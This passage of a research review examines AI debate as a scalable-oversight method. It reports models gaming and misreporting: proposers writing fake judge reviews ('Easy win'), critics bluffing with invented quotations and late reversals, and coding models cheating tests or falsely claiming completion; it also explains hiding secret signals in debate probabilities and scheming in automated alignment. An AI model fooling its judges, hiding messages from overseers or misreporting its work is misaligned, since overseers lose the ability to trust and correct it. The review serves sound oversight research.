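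The results after the peak matter more. The lone proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas the debate-trained proposer's accuracy levelled off and stayed high. Without an answer key, nobody could tell when the lone proposer's accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

The judge's own performance followed the same pattern. To measure it, the team used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge approves A correct and B wrong solutions, and rejects C correct and D wrong ones, the coefficient is

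(AD − BC)/√((A + B)(A + C)(D + B)(D + C))

The coefficient can detect hacking that accuracy can hide. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 70 of those and 15 of the wrong ones. The judge is right 80% of the time, and the coefficient is 0.40. If the proposer's tricks then lead the judge to approve 74 correct and 23 wrong solutions, its accuracy falls only to 76%, but the coefficient drops to 0.17. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily for the lone proposer's judge and held up much longer under debate.

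The training settings may explain part of this stability. To keep the two-player game stable, the team used a learning rate a quarter of the lone proposer's and trained the solutions on only half of each batch. A proposer that learns more slowly will take longer to learn how to fool the judge. Training a lone proposer at the slower rate would help separate the effect of slower learning from the effect of debate. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain why debate also reached a higher peak.

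### How the lone proposer fooled its judge

The lone proposer learned to sound authoritative, take unjustified shortcuts, declare problems flawed and, above all, impersonate the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the same period, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the proposer's steps without testing them.

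In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns that the secretary has already typed letter 8 and wonders how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters either remains or doesn't, which gives 2^7 = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 in the morning, or might receive it after typing some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all 128 sets gives 704 orders.

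After its answer, the proposer wrote imaginary reviews in which the critic and the judge found no errors, and added "Easy win." The real judge accepted 128.

Tricks like this spread easily because they don't depend on the problem. A model can attach a fake review to any solution, whereas a method for counting letters helps only with similar questions. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key did. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, hacking began sooner. They suggest that even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore do a lot of damage.

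### What the critics learned

After a critic was added, the proposer stopped impersonating the judge, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Many of the critic's objections were useful. In one example, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It evaluated the expression at a boundary point, and the critic pointed out in a few sentences that no positive numbers satisfying the problem's condition could reach that point. The judge checked the critic's argument and rejected the solution.

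Other objections were nitpicks, such as complaining that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. These sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. When a critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution about logarithms, the standard judge worked through the algebra and ruled for the proposer.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The team instructed one version to confirm correct solutions and another to make the strongest case against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely later, and both versions ended up nitpicking in the same way. Rewards also overrode instructions when the team told proposers to give convincing wrong answers, and training brought their accuracy back to about the usual peak. The team acknowledges that this is a fairly mild test, because a model that is only following a prompt may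 give up deception more readily than one that learned it in training.

The biggest problem was the length of the critiques. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, they grew much longer, and the critic won almost every game because the judge favoured long answers. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, which makes sense because a proposer that always loses gets the same reward for right and wrong answers and has nothing to learn from. The team therefore penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, although critics with the 150-word limit were more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

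In a separate account of the work, Kenton and colleagues report that critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The researchers don't think the critic has to be honest, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer in deployment. The critic can therefore act like a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of guilt. But the researchers didn't find these tactics reassuring, and they worry that a word limit strict enough to prevent them would also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

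Tricks worked much better on a weaker judge. The team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. The critic then mainly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it.

Letting the proposer rebut the critic improved the verdicts here. In one game the critic told the judge to look very carefully at a step of calculus, without naming any error. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge ruled in its favour. Training with the weakened judge and rebuttals produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttals. The rebuttals did not make the exchange more honest, however, as the proposers also began to use capital letters and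 accuse the critic of misconduct.

### A misled judge can still improve the proposer

At about the same time, another team ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. The proposer and critic were both copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy on new mathematics problems rose more during training than it did in a version without a critic, but less than with an answer key. These results come from one run of each design, so the ranking is tentative.

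Meanwhile, after about 50 training steps in the longer version of the game, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. The critic spoke twice in this version, before and after the proposer's rebuttal, and it learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, another copy of Qwen3-30B, but took longer.

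Although the judge was rejecting so much good work, the proposer still improved because it learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose 70% of its solutions are correct, and the critic's arguments have led the judge to approve only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is right only 42.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. But a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct solutions.

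If the critic's attacks became so effective that the judge approved 1% of each kind, the proposer would learn nothing. Something like this seems to have happened in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits. A fall in the judge's accuracy is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself show that the proposer has stopped improving.

Kenton and colleagues think their judge held up better than the other team's because their problems were harder and their models more capable. The other team's proposer could already solve most of its problems, so they think that team had to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason. The length of the critiques may also matter. Each turn in the other experiment could run to 768 tokens, or very roughly 570 words, several times the limit that kept the critics at Google DeepMind under control.

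### Does the critic itself need training?

Training both players is expensive and hard to balance, so it is worth knowing whether an ordinary, untrained critic would do. In 2026 a team at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this with a cheaper stand-in for training called *best-of-N* selection. Instead of changing the model, one takes many samples of its work and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, then drawing n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the best picks the solution in position k with probability

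(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is selected 2% of the time with one draw and 18% of the time with ten. More draws correspond to more pressure to satisfy the judge's criteria.

Critics can also be strengthened by selection, which means keeping the critique that lowers the judge's score the most. In theory, this helps the judge tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Suppose three critiques of a wrong solution leave the judge 90%, 80% and 10% confident in it, because only the third finds the error, while three critiques of a correct solution leave the judge 60%, 60% and 50% confident. If the scores are averaged, the wrong solution ranks higher, with 60% against 57%. If only the lowest score for each solution counts, the correct one ranks higher, with 50% against 10%.

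The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both players and a smaller Qwen model as the main judge. They generated 50 solutions to each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and Lean proofs, then 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This cost about $500 a question.

On the programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Zhou found a milder effect on other programming problems, where choosing the solution the judge rated highest out of 16 widened the gap between approval and accuracy from 20 to 59 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs.

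Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference overall, but it helped on five of the ten programming questions, where a stronger critic could sometimes calculate a counterexample that a weaker one missed. In one case, the proposer guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre joined to two outer points, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, with the conclusion that the formula happened to work there, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

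The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one outer point. Each trip back to the centre and out again takes two steps and has an even chance of reaching the other point, so the walker needs four more steps on average. The stronger critique had found a genuine counterexample but miscalculated its value, though the judge's verdict was still right. On another question, no critique found a working counterexample, and selecting the most damaging critiques made the results worse.

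### Why the two experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues report almost the opposite result. In their preliminary experiments, a proposer trained against a frozen critic did no better than one trained alone, and they concluded that the critic must learn too. Several differences could explain the conflicting results.

The most important difference between best-of-N and training is probably how far the proposer can adapt. Best-of-N can only select from what the model already writes. A trick that appears in one solution in 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of turning up among 50 samples, while training can make it common once it is rewarded. A proposer in training can therefore learn what a fixed critic misses, much as new attackers learned to beat Go programs that were no longer being trained. The team at Arcadia Alignment accepts that a trained critic might make a difference only under more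 optimization pressure than they applied. Their method also selects solutions separately for each question, so it can't show a proposer learning a trick that works on every question.

The experiments also differ in how many critiques contribute to each score. According to a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post, most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, and choosing the most damaging ones added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. Averaging makes it less likely that one lucky bluff gives a good solution a low score. In the game at Google DeepMind, the judge voted eight times on each exchange, but always on the same critique, so more votes couldn't correct for a bluff. A frozen critic might do better in that game if several of its critiques contributed to each reward.

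The outcome may also depend on the subject. A critic of a program can offer a specific input for the judge to trace. This is harder with a competition problem, where the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right.

Neither result is conclusive. The finding about frozen critics is reported in only one sentence of a long paper, and the best-of-N estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit from a better critic. The results could both be true if a fixed critic is enough at first but becomes inadequate as the proposer improves. An experiment could test this explanation by training proposers on the same problems against fixed and learning critics, with the same number of critiques per solution.

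### Do new rules cure judge hacking or move it?

So far, changes to the rules have mostly led the models to find new ways to exploit the judge. Adding a critic stopped the proposer from impersonating the judge, but the critic then began to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. Word limits stopped this, but the critic turned to nitpicks and emphatic language. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still described preventing exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

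Moving the problem to the critic is still an improvement when only the proposer's answer is used. A proposer trained without a critic gains by making wrong answers look right, which puts errors into the output. A critic that bluffs slows the proposer's learning by making right answers look wrong, but the proposer has a reason to be correct as long as correct answers survive the bluffs more often than wrong ones. In the experiment with the weakened judge, the proposer's accuracy improved even when the team had told both players to mislead the judge.

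Some simpler changes failed. When the team at Google DeepMind had the judge choose the better of two solutions instead of approving or rejecting one, the proposer hacked the judge faster. Requiring the proposer to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Allowing draws between the proposer and critic didn't help either.

One proposal is to penalise the critic heavily whenever the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. But if the same weak judge decides which critiques are spurious, the proposer gains by calling every critique spurious. Making both players submit their final statements at the same time would prevent a late reversal more directly, because neither could wait for the other to finish, but a critic could still bluff in its final statement.

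The most effective change in any of these experiments was Zhou's, which made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposer's. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, and about 1% after this change. If the judge works independently and accepts only a matching answer, it can't accept a wrong answer unless it reaches the same one itself. Its rate of wrong acceptances is therefore no higher than its own error rate on those problems.

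The judge in that experiment could solve 93% of the problems. The method is less useful when the judge is much weaker than the proposer, which is the case debate is meant for. On programming problems, the smallest judge became slightly easier to exploit when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. A judge that accepts only what it can work out for itself will also reject correct answers beyond its ability, so training a proposer on its verdicts would do little to teach the proposer to produce them.

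A more knowledgeable critic may not be enough either. Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with rewards based on the answer key, which the critics never saw. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict. It could often tell which solutions were wrong, so the difficulty seems to be that the judge is hard to persuade or that its votes are too noisy to learn from.

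Training one model for both roles also has a drawback. The model that developers would use as a proposer has also learned, as a critic trained against the weakened judge, to invent quotations. These experiments didn't test whether that habit spreads to its other work. Giving the critic its own copy of the model's weights would keep the two roles separate, but it would double the memory that training requires.

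## Can a false theory survive because it is too complicated to refute?

A false theory can survive if its proposer defends it with an argument so long that the critic knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Two newer debate protocols deal with it in theory, but one makes the proposer write out every step, and the other rejects some true claims. When researchers tried the second with small trained models, the models failed to learn it.

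### How one small check can settle a large question

In the prime-counting debate from the first section, the judge tested only one number, although the dispute was about an enormous range. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how few bits (single yes-or-no symbols) a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly.

Their main technique is *cross-examination*. Suppose a computation of about a million simple steps would answer the question, and each step combines two earlier results by a rule such as "and" or "or". Alice, the proposer, writes down the result of every step. Bob, the critic, either accepts the computation or points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. Bob needs 20 bits to specify one step among a million. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, which are Alice's values for the step's two inputs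 and its result. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, so doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit.

The judge could not read far fewer bits than this, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. But the theorem, like the 2018 proposal, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a false step if there is one.

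### Knowing that an argument is wrong, but not where

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on people debating physics questions under rules based on the 2018 proposal. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the team found ways to counter most of them. For example, when some debaters made a vague statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the team let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. The team found no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

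Suppose an argument has 100 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is wrong. If the critic can name the bad step, the judge checks it and rejects the argument. If the critic can't, a judge who checks five steps at random finds the error only 5% of the time, and would have to check 50 steps for an even chance. With ten bad steps instead of one, five random checks find at least one 42% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a long argument only if random checking would probably have exposed a flaw. The argument must either be fairly short or fail only if many of its steps are wrong.

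In mathematics, a critic can often be certain that an argument contains an error without being able to locate it. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n − 1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. Computers can run similar tests on numbers with hundreds of digits whose factors nobody can find. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob's test proves that at least one of these statements is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor.

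Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof that his test works, saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere, though she doesn't know where. Either way, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and almost every step the judge checks is right.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, whereas a mistake in a short proof would be easier to spot. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss, and there seems to be a general recipe for building them. Alice starts with a false claim F and a statement A that neither debater can settle. She asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second is true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. She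 can split each step again using another unsettled statement, and still only one of the resulting steps is false. After seven rounds of splitting, she has 128 steps. If each unsettled statement is equally likely to be true or false, Bob can only say that each step has a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one.

Honest arguments didn't look very different from dishonest ones. In two honest physics arguments, the debaters had written around 30 statements and completed less than half of the argument. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement. This evidence is informal, however. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the dishonest arguments was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

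### Writing out the whole argument

If Alice has to write out every step in a form that can be checked separately, Bob can go through all 100 and find the bad one. *Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, builds on this idea and limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. In the 2018 version, an honest debater might have needed exponential computation to win. In the 2023 version, the honest debater's work grows only as a polynomial in the length of the written argument, for example in proportion to its square.

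The protocol also allows steps that depend on uncertain human judgement, such as whether a reviewer would find a piece of evidence convincing. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer to the next step is yes, given the answers so far.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number. The protocol combines the two so that neither player controls the result, and uses it to draw a yes or a no with the probability Alice stated.
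3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks her probability is wrong. Otherwise they move on to the next step.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge samples human judgement on that step many times. Bob wins if Alice's probability was too far off, and Alice wins if it wasn't.
5. If Bob never objects, the answer to the last step decides the debate.

The number of samples depends on K, a limit on how strongly the final answer can react to small changes in the human judgements, and not on the length of the argument. But with K = 1, the judge in the proof has to detect and reject errors of 1/600 or more, which takes about 20 million samples or more. A practical version would have to be much less precise.

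Length is the more basic difficulty. A model may reach an answer through a short argument that people can't follow, and according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version that people can judge may be far too long for the model to write. If the longer version squared the number of steps, 10,000 steps would become 100 million.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what doubly-efficient debate gives up. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. In a debate that narrows step by step, the reviewer might claim that one function returns the wrong value, then that a library call inside it is at fault, and finally that the installed version of the library differs from its documentation. A person could check that last claim without reading the rest of the code. Under doubly-efficient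 debate, the first model would have to document every part of the change in advance, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

### Betting on probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, which dates from June 2025, narrows the dispute step by step without requiring the critic to find the error. Alice is the "prover" and Bob the "estimator". They play as follows:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's probability supports her answer.
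2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they are related. He can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
4. His new probabilities imply a figure for the original claim. If it has moved in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference on average, and if it has moved the other way, she loses it.
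5. Alice chooses a subclaim and they repeat the process, with higher stakes at each level. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new figure.

Alice gains whatever Bob loses. The earlier argument with one bad step among 100 shows why obfuscation no longer helps her. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false, that each step is 99% likely to be right, and that exactly one is wrong. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the split. She then has to choose a step and bet against Bob's 99%. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99% of cases where the step is right and loses 0.99 in the other 1%. Her average gain is zero because she doesn't know where the error is either.

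Now suppose that all 100 steps are right and a dishonest Bob gives the same figures. Alice can safely say that 99% is too low, but she gains only 0.01. An honest Alice therefore does only slightly better than a dishonest one, and it would take about 100 debates to notice the difference.

Claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are easier to defend. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If Bob denies that a majority do, he has to doubt at least ten of the 40. However he spreads that doubt across the 40, his probability for one of them must be at least 25 points too low, so Alice can gain at least 0.25 by choosing it.

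### Stability, and the price of safety

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this difference with a number, ρ (rho). Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A split is *ρ-stable* if the overall verdict is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. For a chain of 100 necessary steps, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 100ε, so ρ is 100. In the drug example, the average number of wrong results among the 40 is at most 40ε. The chance that ten or more are wrong is therefore at most 40ε/10, or 4ε, so ρ is 4.

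The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debaters narrow the dispute.

- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d + 1), whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average to at most P/ρ^(d + 1) + η. P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation.

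With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 on average. An Alice who answers only 60% of the questions correctly earns at most 0.6/256 plus the margin, so she has a reason to become more accurate. With ρ = 100, the honest reward could be as low as one in 100 million, which is too small to detect in training.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice can't benefit from a fragile argument. But an honest Alice also loses if every argument she can find is fragile. Mathematical proofs are fragile because one bad step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could send mathematical subclaims to Lean and reserve this kind of debate for uncertain evidence. That seems sensible, but many scientific theories combine plentiful data with a long chain of inference, and the chain would still be fragile.

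The soundness result also has practical limits. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the right answers, so nobody can run it and training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so the debaters would have to divide a 100-step argument over several levels. The guarantee also applies only on average over many questions, so it doesn't certify any single answer.

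The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability didn't support the proof. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

### When the judge is wrong

Both protocols eventually rely on human judgement, which can be wrong in different ways. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* represents a person as a function H that takes a question and returns an answer drawn from a probability distribution. If the errors are random, asking many people helps, as with the panels of judges described earlier. But if a question misleads people so that each of 101 people has an independent 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority even more likely.

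A debater can exploit even rare errors of this kind. Suppose people consistently misjudge one claim in 1,000. The error would hardly be noticeable in a random sample of claims, but a debater who helps to choose which claim reaches the judge can steer towards the misjudged one. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, according to Carro and colleagues. They proposed that diverse juries might reduce the risk, and called for other solutions.

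Experiments suggest that people's errors are at least partly predictable. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as professional jargon, a logical fallacy or an extra supporting reason that made its case longer. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

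The team kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so typical jargon would probably have less effect. But a debater in training would get far more practice at finding what works. The four devices had separate effects of 7 to 11 points, none statistically significant on its own. These were also ordinary free-form debates, so the result shows that rhetoric can bias a judge, but not that a debater could exploit the bias when the judge has only one small claim to check.

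*SLMJury* (2026) shows how much shared mistakes limit a jury, using a formula for the variance of the panel's average error. If each of K judges is wrong with probability e, and their errors have an average correlation of c, the variance is

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)c]/K

Three judges with independent errors cut the variance by two thirds compared with one judge. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, three judges cut it by only 13%, and adding more judges can't cut it by more than 20%. In tests on whether answers were correct, the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, barely above the best single model's 89.55%. Carro and colleagues found that human panels benefited from voting, and they also tried mixed juries of people and models. Discussions that included varied models didn't improve people's accuracy significantly more than discussions among people alone. The debaters in that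 study argued for fixed statements, so nobody was searching for claims on which the jury would fail.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for mistakes in its guarantee. Each application must supply upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these limits are 30% and 5%, a false claim survives one round at most 35% of the time, and five independent rounds at most about 0.5% of the time. These limits don't solve obfuscation. If one step in a 100-step argument is flawed, a check that inspects one random step passes the argument 99% of the time, even if the person never makes a mistake.

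### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater may have many ways to win and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to winning. Holland and colleagues show this for doubly-efficient debate. Suppose many steps are evenly balanced between yes and no, and Alice wants to pass a secret yes or no to someone who reads the transcript. She reports a probability of 50.1% at each of these steps to signal yes, or 49.9% to signal no. With K = 1, the judge would overrule only errors of about 0.17 percentage points or more, so Alice's 0.1-point errors would not make her lose.

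A reader can learn almost nothing about the secret from one answer drawn with these probabilities. But a million such steps will produce about 501,000 yes answers in one case and 499,000 in the other, so a reader who counts them can recover the secret about 98% of the time. The same freedom could let a debater choose true arguments that also influence the judge on an unrelated matter.

To limit this, Holland and colleagues have the critic look for small errors that persist in the same direction over a window of rounds. The check gives the judge more work and addresses only this way of passing on information. Their results are mathematical, so they don't show whether trained models would behave like this.

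### Which assumptions have researchers tested?

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran prover-estimator debate with trained language models on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They started with two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The prover split a claim such as "this is the correct answer" into subclaims, and the estimator gave each a probability. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the final subclaim in place of a person.

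Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, even though its training data included the checkers' verdicts on its subclaims. The prover hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Trials with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters also produced no clear improvement. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%.

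The table compares the main assumptions behind these protocols with the evidence.

| Assumption | Tested? |
|---|---|
| The critic can find the faulty step | Informally. People often couldn't in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. |
| The proposer can write out the whole argument | No direct test. |
| The prover can answer all its own subclaims | Not separately. |
| The splits are stable | Only indirectly. Guan and Hou found that subclaims drifted away from the original claim, but didn't measure ρ. |
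| The estimator's probabilities are good enough that the prover can't beat them | In part. Their accuracy didn't improve consistently, and the prover was too weak to challenge them. |
| Training leads both players to good strategies | Yes, in small models, and it didn't. |
| The final judgement is reliable | In part. The model checkers gave noisy rewards, and rhetoric swayed people in free-form debates. |

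Guan and Hou argue that the failures are structural and not just a matter of scale. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because a model that can't produce relevant subclaims can't play the game. They also list model size and shallow debates among the experiment's limitations, and say that the results don't refute the theory. In Kenton and colleagues' simpler training game, a more capable model learned to solve problems better, but its critics learned to exploit the judge.

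The experiment also did not test obfuscation, since the debates were short and nobody planted hidden flaws in them. Guan and Hou suggest first making the final checks reliable, then training the estimator alone on well-formed subclaims, and finally training both players together and adding hidden flaws. Researchers could run a simpler experiment without any training by planting one error in arguments of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, telling a strong critic that the conclusion is false, and measuring how often the critic finds the bad step.

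## Can the test be trusted for research that nothing else can check?

AI companies hope AI systems will do much of the research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of this research has measurable results, and automated researchers already do well at it. But no proof checker or answer key can settle whether a future, more capable system is safe, and people might discover a wrong answer only after the system has done serious damage. A critic can still catch particular mistakes in such research, but no experiment has shown that surviving a critic's objections makes a safety conclusion trustworthy.

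### Mistakes that reviewers approve

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. Researchers first confirm that the current agents aren't *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective). The agents then study their successor, and people combine the results into an estimate of the probability that it isn't scheming either. If the estimate is good enough, the successor joins the research and helps to assess the generation after it. Over time, the agents take over more of the work, including combining the evidence.

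The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this plan could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They attribute the difficulty to *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, developers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how far those results apply to the real case.

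Training agents on reviewers' approval encourages judge hacking, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test as "scheming_test.py", a file name that could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who knows about this problem can check file names, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that people miss.

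The errors AI models make now are often easier to catch. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples, though newer models have since replaced both. A reviewer can expose this kind of cheating by running the program, but can't do the same with a judgement about how a future system will behave.

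Scientists have often been wrong for a long time and recovered. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

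### Ten reassuring papers

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming. Suppose an honest system always produces a reassuring result, and a scheming one does so in a third of experiments. If the experiments are independent, a scheming system produces ten reassuring results with probability (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. An assessor who began with even odds would then put the chance of scheming at about 0.002%.

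Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every experiment look reassuring. A scheming system would then pass all ten at least 10% of the time. If we start from even odds and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming is about 9%, more than 5,000 times the first estimate.

A blind spot imposed the same limit in the survival model. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would add almost nothing, and a critic that checked the papers one at a time might find no fault in any of them, so it would have to attack the theory they share.

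Assumptions shared between papers are easy to identify when the papers state the theory, but others are hard to identify. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers share biases too. The relationships between papers can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once. An assessor could reduce the number of relationships to consider by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

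Debate doesn't yet solve this problem. Splitting a question into smaller ones helps if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but some parts will be matters of judgement too. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much larger one. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator state how subclaims are related, but the estimator must still judge those relationships correctly. The small models that Guan and Hou trained did not reliably learn to judge even single subclaims.

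Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, helped invent debate and prover-estimator debate, so this criticism doesn't come from someone hostile to the method.

### Problems that come with a score

Two studies from Anthropic show what automated researchers can do when someone has already decided what to measure. In the earlier one, copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. Their score was the *performance gap recovered*:

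(score achieved − weak model's score)/(score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and a strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%, a method that reaches 79.4% recovers 0.97 of the gap. Anthropic reports that Claude's final result on its chat dataset was 0.97, after 800 cumulative hours of research that cost about $18,000.

The later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), tested whether Claude could correct ten known failures in a model, including deception. Claude found methods that improved the results for all ten. 28 human researchers also had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on the relevant failure. On deception, Claude closed 85% of what Anthropic calls the "safety gap", while the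 human researchers closed 20%. Researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

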